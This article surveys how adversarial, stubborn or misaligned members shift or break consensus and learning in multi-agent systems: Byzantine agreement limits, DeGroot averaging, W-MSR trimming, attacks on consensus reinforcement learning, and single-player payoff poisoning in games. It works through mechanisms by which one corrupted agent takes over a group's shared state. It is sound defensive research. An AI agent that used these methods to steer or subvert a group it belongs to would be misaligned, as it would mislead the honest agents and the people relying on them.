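# Stability of collective fixed points when some agents are adversarial or misaligned

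## Collective fixed points and corrupted members

A collective fixed point is a joint state of a group of agents that the group's own update rule leaves unchanged. A group reaches one when sensors average their readings until they agree on one temperature, when phones jointly train a keyboard model until further rounds stop changing it, or when language model agents all come to use the same word for the same thing. Researchers who study the stability of these states ask what happens to them when some agents are faulty, learn from tampered data, refuse to change their state or pursue other goals. The oldest results come from distributed computing around 1980, and later work comes from control theory, machine learning and game theory. The question now also applies to AI agents that interact with one another. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, lists trading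 agents that negotiate on market platforms and assistants that arrange appointments between people, and argues that nobody can predict how such groups behave by examining the agents one at a time.

In a simple example, three agents hold the numbers 2, 4 and 9. In every round, each agent moves halfway from its own number to the average of all three, which is 5. They hold 3.5, 4.5 and 7 after one round, then 4.25, 4.75 and 6 after two, and they converge to 5, 5, 5. This is a collective fixed point because the rule leaves every agent's number unchanged. Any three equal numbers form a collective fixed point, and the starting numbers determine which one the group reaches.

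Suppose the third agent now keeps reporting 9 whatever the others report. The other two gradually move up until all three are at 9. An honest member is an agent that follows the agreed rule on its own uncorrupted data. A corrupted member is one that departs from the rule or learns from tampered data, whatever the cause. This group has n = 3 members, of which f = 1 is corrupted. On their own, the two honest members would have settled at 3. The displacement is the distance between that value and the one they actually settle at, which here is 6.

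Corruption can stop a group from settling, shift where it settles, or push it into a different settled state that persists after the corruption ends. A group can suffer any one of these harms without the others. The three agents above still settle, but 6 away from where they should. If the stubborn third agent then left, the other two would stay at 9, because (9, 9) is a fixed point for them, just as (3, 3) is.

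### How far a small corruption can move the group

An update rule is a contraction if each round shrinks the distance between any two states to at most c times its previous value, for some fixed c below 1. If c is 0.5, for example, two states at distance 10 end up at most 5 apart after one round. Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* presents the classical result, published by Stefan Banach in 1922, that a contraction on any space without gaps has exactly one fixed point and the group converges to it from every starting state.

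For contractions, a short argument limits the displacement. Write H for the honest update and G for the update that takes place with corrupted members present, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e in a single round. Let x be the fixed point of H and y the fixed point of G. Then

|x − y| = |H(x) − G(y)| ≤ |H(x) − H(y)| + |H(y) − G(y)| ≤ c|x − y| + e,

and moving c|x − y| to the left and dividing by 1 − c gives

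|x − y| ≤ e/(1 − c).

Bargetz and Reich (2019), in *Generic Convergence of Sequences of Successive Approximations in Banach Spaces*, prove the bound in the same way. With c = 0.9 and a push of e = 0.1 per round, the bound is e/(1 − c) = 0.1/0.1 = 1. This is ten times the size of a single push because the pushes add up and the honest rule removes only a tenth of the accumulated error each round. At c = 0.99, the same push could move the group by 10.

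A group can suffer the full displacement. Suppose two honest members measured 2 and 4, and each repeatedly sets its number to 0.9 times the average of all reports plus 0.1 times its own measurement. Alone, they settle at 2.9 and 3.1. A corrupted third member then joins and always reports a number one third above the current average of the other two. This raises each honest update by 0.1, and the pair settles at 3.9 and 4.1. Each honest member has moved by 1, although the corrupted member's report was never more than one third above their average.

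If the corrupted member instead alternates between a third above and a third below, the honest pair never settles, but its average swings only about 0.05 either side of 3. The same reasoning applies to any sequence of pushes. If none exceeds e, the distance to the honest fixed point after each round is at most e plus c times the previous distance, so in the long run it cannot stay above e/(1 − c). When the pushes stop, the group returns to the honest fixed point. With c = 0.9, less than a tenth of the displacement remains after 22 rounds.

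The inequality can also be used to bound the group's distance from the honest fixed point. Vacher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound*, states it for machine learning: if one application of the rule moves a state by at most e, that state lies within e/(1 − c) of the fixed point. Someone who knows the honest rule and its c could apply the rule once, on clean inputs, to the state the group has reached, and calculate the bound from how far the state moves.

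### Where the bound gives no protection

The bound guarantees nothing if e has no limit. In a group of ten that takes plain averages, nine honest members at 3 contribute 27 to the sum, and a tenth member that wants the average to be 50 can report 473. No value of c prevents this. Robust aggregation rules are used for this reason, because they combine updates in ways that limit how much a minority of corrupted members can affect the result.

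It is also empty if c equals 1, as in pure averaging. Two groups that have already agreed, one on 3 and the other on 9, stay 6 apart however long they average. Nothing in the rule pulls a displaced group back, so small pushes accumulate without limit. Among the earlier agents that move halfway to the average in each round, the corrupted member that reports 1/3 more than the other two raises their average by only 1/18 per round, but this adds up to 100 after 1,800 rounds. Bringing states closer together without a uniform factor is not enough either. Conrad gives the example of a rule that replaces x by x + 1/x, for numbers from 1 upwards. It brings any two numbers closer together but increases every one of them, so it has no fixed point.

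A construction that Bargetz and Reich use for another purpose shows why a stubborn agent needs so little influence over a group of this kind. If a rule never increases distances, mixing in a pull of weight δ towards a chosen point produces a contraction with factor at most 1 − δ, which has a single fixed point. If the original rule is pure averaging and the chosen point is "everyone at 9", the group ends up there whether δ is a half or a millionth, and δ affects only how quickly it does so. In the bound, e and 1 − c both shrink in proportion to δ, so the ratio of e to 1 − c stays as large as the whole space of possible states.

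The same divide appears in model training. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent in which a server improves a model in small steps proposed by its workers, some of whom can send anything. It bounds how much the finished model's loss (its error on an example) could change if one honest training example changed. For losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount μ, the corrupted workers add a term to this bound that does not grow with the number of rounds. For losses that are convex but may be flat at the minimum, the added term grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The term for the first kind of loss has the form e/(1 − c). Here c is 1 − γμ, the factor by which a step of size γ shrinks distances, and e, the corruption per step, is proportional to γ, so γ cancels.

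The last gap arises when the rule shrinks distances only near a fixed point and there are several fixed points. One of Conrad's examples is the rule that replaces x by the average of x and 3/x, a standard way to compute the square root of 3. From 1.5 upwards it is a contraction with c = 1/2, and small disturbances around 1.732 die out. But −1.732 is also a fixed point, and every negative number leads there. A single push of 2 moves the state from 1.732 to −0.268, and the unmodified rule then takes it to −1.732. The effect of the push is permanent, whereas under a true contraction it would fade. Social conventions have this structure, which is why studies of them look for a critical mass, the smallest group of determined dissenters that overturns an established convention. For groups with several fixed points, e/(1 − c) does not measure how large a push is needed to take the state out of its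 neighbourhood.

### Kinds of corrupted member

How large e can get depends on what a corrupted member can do, so researchers mostly classify such members by their powers rather than their motives. The widest class is the Byzantine member, which may send anything at all, including different messages to different agents. In the model of Boudou and colleagues, Byzantine workers may also collude and see all communication between the honest workers and the server. These workers need not be deliberate attackers, since the causes listed include intermittent data corruption and hardware failure. A guarantee has to hold for the worst message a broken machine might send, which is the message a clever enemy would choose.

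A stubborn member repeats one position and never updates it. A jammed thermometer does this by accident and a campaigner on purpose, but their messages look alike. Stubborn members who all promote the same alternative convention form a committed minority.

Members with poisoned data are a different case because they follow the rule faithfully. Someone may have tampered with their data, or it may contain labelling errors, and the members may not know. The harm is limited because every update must be one that the rule produces from some dataset, and the dataset is fixed before training starts, whereas a Byzantine worker can watch the others and adapt. For convex losses and one particular robust aggregation rule, Boudou and colleagues found that f poisoned workers out of n increase the trained model's sensitivity by an amount of order f/(n − f). With Byzantine workers, the increase is at least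 of order √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third of the group or more. Constant factors aside, 49 corrupted workers out of 100 give 0.96 in the first formula and 4.9 in the second.

Finally, a member can be fully competent but have a different objective. Schroeder de Witt's definition of a multi-agent system allows for this, since members may pursue their own aims or those of whoever they act for. For example, an agent may be designed to bargain openly for its client, or a model may pursue a goal its developers never intended. Such a member learns and adapts like the others, so it may not look faulty.

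A Byzantine member can imitate any of these, so a defence proved against Byzantine members covers them all. Because the proof assumes the worst case, it may require far more honest members than are needed to tolerate a jammed thermometer.

### The Byzantine generals

An agent that tells different things to different agents can prevent the honest members from reaching any common state, not just shift the state they reach. Computer engineers had generally assumed that a system needed only three processors to tolerate a fault in one of them. In 1980, Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three are not enough if the faulty processor sends inconsistent information to the other two.

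*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story, from which Byzantine members get their name. A commanding general sends lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. Messages always arrive and the receiver knows who sent them, but they are oral, so a traitor who passes on an order can misreport it.

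With three generals and one traitor this is impossible. In one case, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2, a traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack because the commander is loyal. In a second case, the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports "retreat" to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat in the second case because it heard "retreat" from the commander. The two lieutenants, both loyal in this case, then do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of such informal arguments, having seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and refer to the 1980 paper for the rigorous version.

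Agreement among n generals, f of whom are traitors, requires n to be at least 3f + 1. Suppose a method let 3f generals agree despite f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating f of the 3f. One traitor among the three would control only f simulated generals, so the method would let three generals agree despite one traitor, which is impossible.

Four generals are also enough to tolerate one traitor. The lieutenants tell one another what order they heard, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, which outweighs a lie from the traitor. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they share the same three reports and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit stays the same when agreement need only be approximate,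 for example when the lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another.

With unforgeable signatures, a lieutenant can no longer alter what the commander signed, so the loyal generals can agree on the order however many traitors there are.

A trusted server removes the difficulty in another way. Every member reports to the server, which sends one result to everybody, so a corrupted member can still lie but cannot split the honest members by telling them different lies. The server still needs a way to decide which reports to trust. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, show that no deterministic method can guarantee any accuracy once f reaches n/2. For example, suppose ten agents are choosing a meeting place on a road, and five report that kilometre 0 suits them best while the other five report kilometre 100. If five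 may be lying, either group could be the honest one. The server receives the same ten reports in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which is far off in at least one of them.

A group of ten can therefore tolerate four corrupted members with a trusted server, and three without a server or signatures. Liu and colleagues note that when f is below n/3, agents who can all reach one another directly can imitate the server by exchanging messages. These limits apply to the best possible method. A particular method's breakdown point, the corrupted fraction at which it loses its guarantee altogether, can be much lower. For plain averaging it is zero, because one Byzantine member is enough to break the guarantee in a group of any size.

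## Agents that average their neighbours' values

In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974, every agent repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own number and those it receives from its neighbours. If x_i(t) is agent i's number after t rounds and w_ij is the weight that agent i puts on agent j, then

x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. For example, three agents that start at 2, 4 and 9 could each give a weight of 2/3 to their own value and 1/6 to each of the others. Engineers use this rule to combine sensor readings and coordinate vehicles, and social scientists use it to model how opinions spread.

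LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, give the condition for agreement in a fixed network where every agent keeps some weight on its own value. The group agrees from every starting point if and only if at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through a chain of neighbours.

### One stubborn member

The chains of links that let a group agree also let one stubborn member pull every honest agent towards its own number. Suppose this member, s, sends the number b in every round, and a chain of at most d links leads from s to each honest agent. Let α be the smallest positive weight in the network, and let D be the largest distance, at a given moment, between b and any honest agent's number.

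After d more rounds, each honest agent's number is a weighted average of the numbers that the group held at that moment. Each link in the chain passes on a share of at least α, and s always holds b, so b has a total weight of at least α^d in this average. The remaining weight, at most 1 − α^d, falls on numbers no further than D from b. Every honest agent is therefore within

(1 − α^d) D

of b. The next d rounds shrink the distance by at least the same factor again, and so on, so all the honest agents converge to b.

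This argument holds for any number of honest agents. A larger group may have smaller weights and longer chains, which slow the takeover but don't prevent it. In terms of the displacement bound, the stubborn member turns pure averaging into a contraction whose only fixed point has everyone at b.

Suppose five agents share their numbers each round, and each honest agent replaces its own number with the average of all five. Four are honest and start at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so without the fifth they would settle at 2.5. The fifth always sends 100. Each honest agent holds 110/5 = 22 after one round, 37.6 after two and 50.08 after three. Their distance from 100 shrinks by a fifth every round, and after 21 rounds they are above 99. The honest agents hold identical numbers from the first round onwards, so their agreement is not evidence that the value is sound.

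### Discarding extreme values

In 1986, Danny Dolev and colleagues studied a defence for networks in which every member receives every other member's value. In their problem, approximate agreement, the honest members' values must end up close together and within the range of those members' starting values, even if up to F members are Byzantine. According to LeBlanc and colleagues, each member discarded the F largest and F smallest values it received and averaged a selection of the rest.

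The Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, extends this idea to networks in which agents have only some of the others as neighbours. It assumes that at most F of an agent's neighbours are corrupted, without the agent knowing which. In each round, an honest agent takes three steps:

1. It sorts the numbers it has received from its neighbours.
2. Among the numbers larger than its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Among those smaller than its own, it discards the F smallest in the same way.
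3. It moves to a weighted average of its own number and the ones that remain.

An agent never discards its own value, the only one it can be sure of, whereas under the older rule it could. It also needs no information about the network beyond its neighbours.

With F = 1, the group of five resists its member that sends 100. The agent at 1 discards 100 and has nothing below it to discard, so it averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 and moves to 2.5. The agents at 2, 3 and 4 each discard 100 and 1, average 2, 3 and 4, and move to 3. In the next round, the three agents at 3 discard 100 and 2.5 and stay at 3, while the fourth moves from 2.5 to 2.875. The three agents at 3 make up three quarters of the fourth agent's average, so each round closes three quarters of its remaining gap, and after a few more rounds all four are practically at 3.

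The displacement is now 0.5 instead of 97.5. Some displacement remains because the agents could not tell which extreme value was false, so most of them also discarded the honest 1. If the fifth member always sends −100 instead, the group settles at 2. A plausible false value can do slightly more harm than an extreme one. If the fifth member always sends 4, the group settles at about 3.08, because the honest agent that also starts at 4 does not discard it.

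The honest agents stay inside their starting range in any network. Only corrupted neighbours can send a number above all the honest ones. An agent has at most F such neighbours, so it discards all of these numbers, and the same holds at the lower end. Everything it keeps lies between the lowest and highest honest numbers, and so does the average. The guarantee does not determine where in the range the group will settle. LeBlanc and colleagues remark that the corrupted agent in one of their simulations could bring the group to any value in the honest range by starting at that value and never changing it. This claim looks too strong near the ends of the range, where honest agents would keep discarding the constant value as extreme, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

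### Networks in which trimming works

Whether the honest agents also agree depends on which agents receive values from which others. A common measure of a network's resilience is its connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it. Classical results show that a connectivity of 2F + 1 is enough for consensus despite F corrupted agents, if each sends the same message to all its neighbours. The methods behind these results need information about the wider network, such as the separate routes a message can take. W-MSR doesn't use this information, and with the same connectivity it can fail to reach consensus even when no agents are corrupted.

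LeBlanc and colleagues show this with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent receives values from all the other members of its own group and from exactly two members of the other group. The network's connectivity is 5, which is 2F + 1 for F = 2. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, each agent at 0 receives two 10s, discards both, and averages the 0s that remain. Each agent at 10 likewise discards the two 0s it receives, so no agent ever changes its value.

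The two groups have many links between them, but the links are spread so evenly that trimming removes every value an agent receives from the other group. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a different measure. A set of agents is r-reachable if at least one of its members has at least r neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty, disjoint sets of agents, at least one set is r-reachable. Each of the eight agents has only two neighbours in the other group, so neither group is 3-reachable and the network is not 3-robust.

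An r-robust network may still depend on one agent in each set. In another of their examples, the network is 3-robust, but two particular sets each contain only one agent with three outside neighbours. If an attacker corrupts these two agents and they never change their values, the honest members of the two sets stay apart when F = 2. The definition of (r, s)-robustness therefore also counts the agents that have enough outside neighbours. For every two non-empty sets with no member in common, at least one of these conditions must hold:

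- every agent in one of the sets has at least r neighbours outside that set;
- the two sets together contain at least s agents with at least r neighbours outside their own set.

LeBlanc and colleagues call a corrupted agent malicious if it can choose its values freely but must send the same value to all its neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. If at most F agents in the whole network are malicious, W-MSR brings the honest agents to agreement exactly when the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

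The condition is necessary. If it fails, there are two sets in which at most F agents altogether have more than F neighbours outside their own set, and each set also contains at least one other agent. Let one set start at 0, the other at 10, and everyone else in between. An adversary can corrupt the agents with more than F outside neighbours and make them keep their initial values. Every honest agent in the two sets then has at most F outside neighbours and discards their values, so the two sets stay at 0 and 10 and never agree.

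The condition is also sufficient. The highest honest value never rises and the lowest never falls, so each approaches a limit. If the limits differed, the agents near the top and the agents near the bottom would form two separate sets. Robustness ensures that some honest agent in one of these sets has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it. That agent can discard at most F of those neighbours' values, so at least one remains and moves the agent's own value away from the extreme. By the same argument, one of the sets has no honest agents left after finitely many rounds, so the limits must be equal.

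In a large network, it may be more realistic to limit the number of corrupted neighbours each honest agent has than the total number of corrupted agents. If every honest agent has at most F malicious neighbours, a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough. A 2F-robust network may not be, because an agent can have 2F outside neighbours of which F are corrupted and repeat its own value, while it discards the F honest values because they differ. With one more honest outside neighbour, it could not discard all the honest values. LeBlanc and colleagues prove only that (F + 1)-robustness is necessary, so some networks between the two levels may also work.

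When the corrupted members are Byzantine, the network that remains after removing them must be (F + 1)-robust. This condition is necessary and sufficient whether F limits the total number of corrupted members or the number among each honest agent's neighbours. A (2F + 1)-robust network meets it wherever the corrupted members are, because removing up to F neighbours from each agent lowers robustness by at most F.

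If every agent receives every other agent's values, the robustness is n/2, rounded up, the maximum for any network of n agents. The conditions reduce to n ≥ 2F + 1 for malicious members and n ≥ 3F + 1 for Byzantine ones. These match the limits with and without a trusted server, respectively, because a broadcast, like a server, gives everyone the same message. Five fully connected agents can tolerate two malicious members or one Byzantine member.

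Sparser networks need careful design. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) treats the stronger requirement as a trade-off for a method that takes little computation. Checking whether a network meets the requirement takes a lot of computation, because the definition covers every pair of sets, and a network of 14 agents has about 2.4 million pairs. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient test for arbitrary networks, but they show how to build a robust one by adding agents. If a network is (r, s)-robust, it remains so when a new agent joins and receives values from at least r + s − 1 existing members. For the network to withstand F malicious members, each new agent therefore needs 2F + 1 incoming links. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives systematic ways to reach the maximum robustness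 with the fewest links.

Agreement still follows if the network is robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds, rather than in all of them. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1 and made the best-connected one malicious. Under plain averaging, the malicious agent drove the others out of this range and kept them from agreeing. Under W-MSR, the others agreed on a value within the range. When the simulation dropped about half of the links in nine rounds out of ten, the agents took longer to agree, but the attack still failed.

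### Reinforcement learners that average their estimates

Agents can also average the parameters of a model while they learn it. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to get more reward. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and the actor shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than this estimate.

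*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) examines a version for teams in which each agent sees only its own reward but the goal is to maximise the team's average reward. Each agent fits a critic and a model of the team's reward to its own experience, then averages the parameters of both with those of its neighbours. This lets every agent's rewards influence every other agent's estimates without any agent having to reveal its rewards.

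The adversary in their study follows the procedure but skips the averaging. It learns only from its own reward, which it may have made up. Its parameters change while it learns, so it is not strictly stubborn, but nothing the other agents send affects them. Once its parameters settle, the other agents' parameters converge to them, just as the honest numbers converged to b. Policies change more slowly than estimates, so each agent ends up improving its policy according to the adversary's reward. Figura and colleagues prove this for a network with a single adversary. In their simulation, five agents moved on a six-by-six grid, each with a target cell. After 200 training episodes without an adversary, all five reached their targets, but when one of the five was an adversary, only that agent reached its target.

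Trimming each parameter separately can fail as a defence against adversarial agents. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They model the average reward with two parameters, its value in the first state and the change from the first state to the second. The correct values are 2 and −4. A Byzantine agent always sends 5 and −10. The honest agents discard the largest and smallest value of each parameter, but their estimate for the first state still rises above 3, the highest reward any of them receives there.

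W-MSR's range guarantee covers only averaging, but these agents also take learning steps between rounds of averaging. Trimming pushes the level up and the change down, because in each case it discards an honest value at the opposite end along with the false one. This makes the estimate for the second state too low, and the learning steps compensate by raising the level further.

Their alternative makes use of the fact that all agents describe a state by the same list of numbers, its feature vector φ. In one learning step of a linear model, an agent moves its parameters only in the direction of φ, by an amount proportional to its prediction error. A neighbour can therefore estimate the error from the parameters it receives. Agent i computes

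φ · (v_j − v_i) / (γ‖φ‖²),

where v_j is what agent j sent after its learning step, v_i is what agent i held before its own, and γ is the step size. The result is exact if the two agents held the same parameters beforehand. Agent i then applies W-MSR to these single numbers and moves its own parameters along φ by the resulting average. A Byzantine agent may send any list of parameters it likes, but it contributes only one number to each update. The number of honest agents required does not grow with the number of parameters, as it does in methods that guarantee exact agreement on whole vectors.

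The paper's theorems assume linear models, bounded rewards, suitably shrinking step sizes, a (2F + 1)-robust network and at most F Byzantine agents in the whole network, although the abstract allows F around each honest agent. Under the theorems' conditions, the honest agents' estimates agree in the long run with probability 1. They end up within a bounded distance of the estimates that the honest agents' average reward would produce. This distance grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards. If all honest agents receive the same reward, the distance is zero, so corrupted messages have no lasting effect on the estimates.

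The guarantee for policies is weaker. The honest agents' policies converge to the neighbourhood of a policy that is locally best for their team, according to the team's estimates and given the Byzantine agents' behaviour. If a Byzantine agent blocks a corridor, the honest agents may learn a good way around it, but they may still do worse than they would have without that agent. The theorem also assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies settle, and that they change more slowly than the honest agents' estimates. An attacker has no reason to meet these assumptions. If it keeps changing its behaviour, the honest agents still pursue their team's reward, but the theorem no longer guarantees that their policies converge.

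Figura and colleagues trained five agents for 10,000 episodes on a similar grid, using neural networks, which the proofs do not cover. The adversaries in these experiments were free to keep changing. The team faced a greedy adversary that ignored the others' parameters, a faulty one that always sent the same parameters, and a strategic one that trained the shared estimates on the negative of the team's reward. Without trimming, each adversary ruined the team's performance. When agents discarded one value on each side, the team learned near-optimal policies against all three, and trimming made almost no difference when no adversary was present. Each result is an average of five runs with at most one adversary among five agents, so the experiments are weak evidence about larger teams or several attackers at once.

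### One informed member

A group that a single liar can take over is also one that a single well-informed member can correct. Popescu, Syatriadi and Vaidya (2026), in *Anchoring and Mixed-Norm Contractions in Averaging-Learning Dynamics*, add a source of truth to the DeGroot model. Some agents receive feedback on how far they are from the true value σ, and they correct a fraction ε_i of this error in every round:

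x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + ε_i (σ − x_i(t)).

Agents without feedback have ε_i = 0. If the weights are fixed and no agent's ε_i is larger than the weight w_ii it puts on itself, the whole group reaches σ from every starting point if and only if each agent can be reached through a chain of neighbours that starts at some agent with feedback. One agent with feedback can be enough for a group of any size.

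The proof tracks the errors x_i − σ. An ordinary agent averages errors with weights that add up to 1, so averaging alone removes no error. An informed agent's weights add up to only 1 − ε_i, so some of the error disappears there in every round. Because the chains connect everyone to that agent, this reduction eventually reaches the whole group.

A stubborn member creates the same kind of loss. The argument now uses each honest agent's distance from b instead of σ. The stubborn member's distance is zero, so if an honest agent puts weight on the stubborn member, that agent's weights on the remaining distances add up to less than 1. By the same theorem, all the distances shrink to zero. The argument doesn't depend on whether b is true, so plain averaging moves a group towards any fixed value that keeps entering it through one of its members.

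The liar also moves the group faster than an informed agent that keeps averaging. Suppose the fifth agent in the earlier group averages like the others but also corrects its error with ε = 1/5, the most that this theorem allows there. The group then needs about 130 rounds to remove 99% of its error, compared with 21 for the stubborn member, because the informed agent keeps moving back towards the others.

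If a group contains both, it can settle into a lasting compromise. In an example from Popescu and colleagues, agent 1 puts all its weight on itself. Agent 2 averages agents 1 and 3, agent 3 copies agent 4, agent 4 copies agent 5, and agent 5 puts weight 3/4 on itself and 1/4 on agent 2. Let the true value be 0 and let agent 1 start at 10. If only agent 5 receives feedback, with ε = 1/2, the five agents settle at 10, 6, 2, 2 and 2. If agent 1 receives the feedback instead, all five reach 0. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents always give some weight to their starting opinions, produces similar lasting disagreement.

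The result for one informed agent covers fixed networks. For changing networks in which feedback fades over time, one of the paper's theorems requires the smallest ε in the group at each round to sum to infinity over all rounds. A group with even one permanently uninformed member cannot meet this condition. The agents still converge to the truth if random noise dies away, but they keep fluctuating if it persists.

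Trimming excludes informed agents as well as stubborn ones. If the fifth agent sends 100 because 100 is the correct value, the W-MSR agents discard it and still settle at 3. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) gives conditions under which a W-MSR network can still agree on any given reference value. Additional informed agents help. If two members of a fully connected group both send 100 and the others discard only one value on each side, one of the two messages always gets through and the whole group moves to 100. Two adversarial agents could move the group in the same way by sending the same false value.

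## Players learning a game when one has falsified payoffs or other goals

In a game, each player wants the highest payoff for itself, unlike the reinforcement learners in the previous section, which worked towards a team's average reward. Each player's payoff depends on what the others do as well as on its own action. A joint choice of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own action. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes it as a fixed point at which every player has correct beliefs about the others and plays a best response to them.

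Suppose two firms sell the same product. They produce x₁ and x₂ units at no cost, and the price is 12 − x₁ − x₂. Firm 1's profit is

u₁ = x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂),

which is highest at x₁ = 6 − x₂/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. If both start at 0 and repeatedly switch to their best responses, they produce 6 each, then 3, 4.5 and 3.75, and converge to 4. Economists call this kind of game Cournot competition.

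Other games have several equilibria, or learners that circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Strongly monotone games rule out the first problem and, for learners that take suitably small steps, the second. Let v(x) list the slope of each player's payoff in its own action when the joint action is x. The game is β-strongly monotone, for some β above 0, if any two joint actions x and x′ satisfy

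(x′ − x) · (v(x′) − v(x)) ≤ −β‖x′ − x‖².

There cannot be two different equilibria where all slopes are zero, because the left side of the inequality would be 0 and the right side negative. When payoffs are smooth and every player takes small steps up its own slope, the same inequality makes the joint update a contraction. The two firms' game has β = 1.

### Falsifying one player's payoffs

Learners often see only the payoffs of the actions they take, but they can still estimate the slope of their payoff function by varying their actions slightly at random. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who falsifies the payoffs that one player observes can move the whole group to a different equilibrium without controlling anyone's actions.

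If firm 1 is the victim, the attacker chooses a shift δ and replaces its profit with

ũ₁(x₁, x₂) = u₁(x₁ + δ, x₂) − u₁(B, x₂) + u₁(B − δ, x₂),

where B is firm 1's true best response to x₂. The first term makes the best response appear to be B − δ. The other two depend only on firm 2's output, so they don't affect which action looks best to firm 1. They are there to make the attack cheap: at x₁ = B − δ the first two terms cancel, and firm 1 sees its true profit.

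Take δ = 0.3. At the original equilibrium, firm 1 earns 16 but sees 15.82. If it cuts its output to 3.7, it sees 15.91, its true profit at that output, so the cut appears profitable. The firms now settle where x₁ = 5.7 − x₂/2 and x₂ = 6 − x₁/2, which gives 3.6 and 4.2. Firm 1 has moved by 0.4, more than the 0.3 shift in its best response, because firm 2 responds to the cut by producing more, which lowers firm 1's best response further. Firm 2 has moved by 0.2, although all its observations are genuine. The displacement bound, with c = 1/2 for best responses in this game, allows a move of up to 0.6.

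In this game the falsification is 2δ(B − δ − x₁), or 0.6 times the gap between firm 1's output and its apparent best response. It shrinks to zero as the firms settle, so firm 1 sees its true profit at outputs of 3.6 and 4.2. The attacker still has to remain in place, because otherwise firm 1 could discover that producing 3.9 earns more.

The attack works against any learning algorithm with a guaranteed rate of convergence in strongly monotone games. If δ is small enough, the falsified game is also strongly monotone, so the algorithm converges to that game's equilibrium at its usual rate. For quadratic payoffs like these, δ can be any size, but it is more limited for payoffs whose curvature varies.

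Suppose an algorithm's root mean square distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as t^(−α), where t is the number of rounds. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected total falsification over T rounds is then at most of order T^(1 − 2α/3). Attacking faster learners takes less falsification because they spend fewer rounds far from the new equilibrium. The best possible rate with this kind of feedback is α = 1/4, which gives T^(5/6). The average falsification per round therefore tends to zero, but halving the bound on it takes 64 times as many rounds.

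The attacker must know the victim's payoff function and see everyone's actions in each round. By the same calculation, with n identical firms, the victim cuts its output by 2δn/(n + 1) and each of the others raises its output by 2δ/(n + 1). Adding firms therefore reduces the effect on each bystander but not on the victim.

Yao and colleagues simulated 10, 50 and 100 firms, and in each case the attack on one firm kept the group away from its equilibrium. But the shift they used was large. With δ = 10 and 10 firms, the formula gives a cut of about 18 units in the victim's output, which is more than its equilibrium output of 16.4. The simulations confirm that the attack works, but they are a poor test of how subtle it can be.

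### Slower learning as a defence

Yao and colleagues analyse a defence that changes the learning rate of MD-SCB, an existing algorithm with the best possible rate of convergence. In each round t, a player tries a random variation of its action, estimates the slope from the payoff it sees, and takes a step using a learning rate that shrinks as t^(−ϕ). Ordinary noise in the payoffs averages out because it is unrelated to the direction the player tried. Falsification can depend on that direction, so it biases the estimated slope. A learning rate that shrinks faster limits how much this bias accumulates.

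If the total falsification after t rounds is at most of order t^ρ, with ρ below 1, the designer can set ϕ = (2/3)(ρ + 1/2). If ρ is at least 1/4, the mean squared distance from the true equilibrium then shrinks at least as fast as T^(−2(1 − ρ)/3). The designer has to estimate ρ in advance, and convergence slows as ρ grows. Without an attack, the usual setting of ϕ = 1/2 gives T^(−1/2), so reducing the squared error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. For ρ = 0.85 the guarantee is only T^(−0.1), and at that rate the same improvement takes ten billion times as many rounds, which is too slow to be of much practical use.

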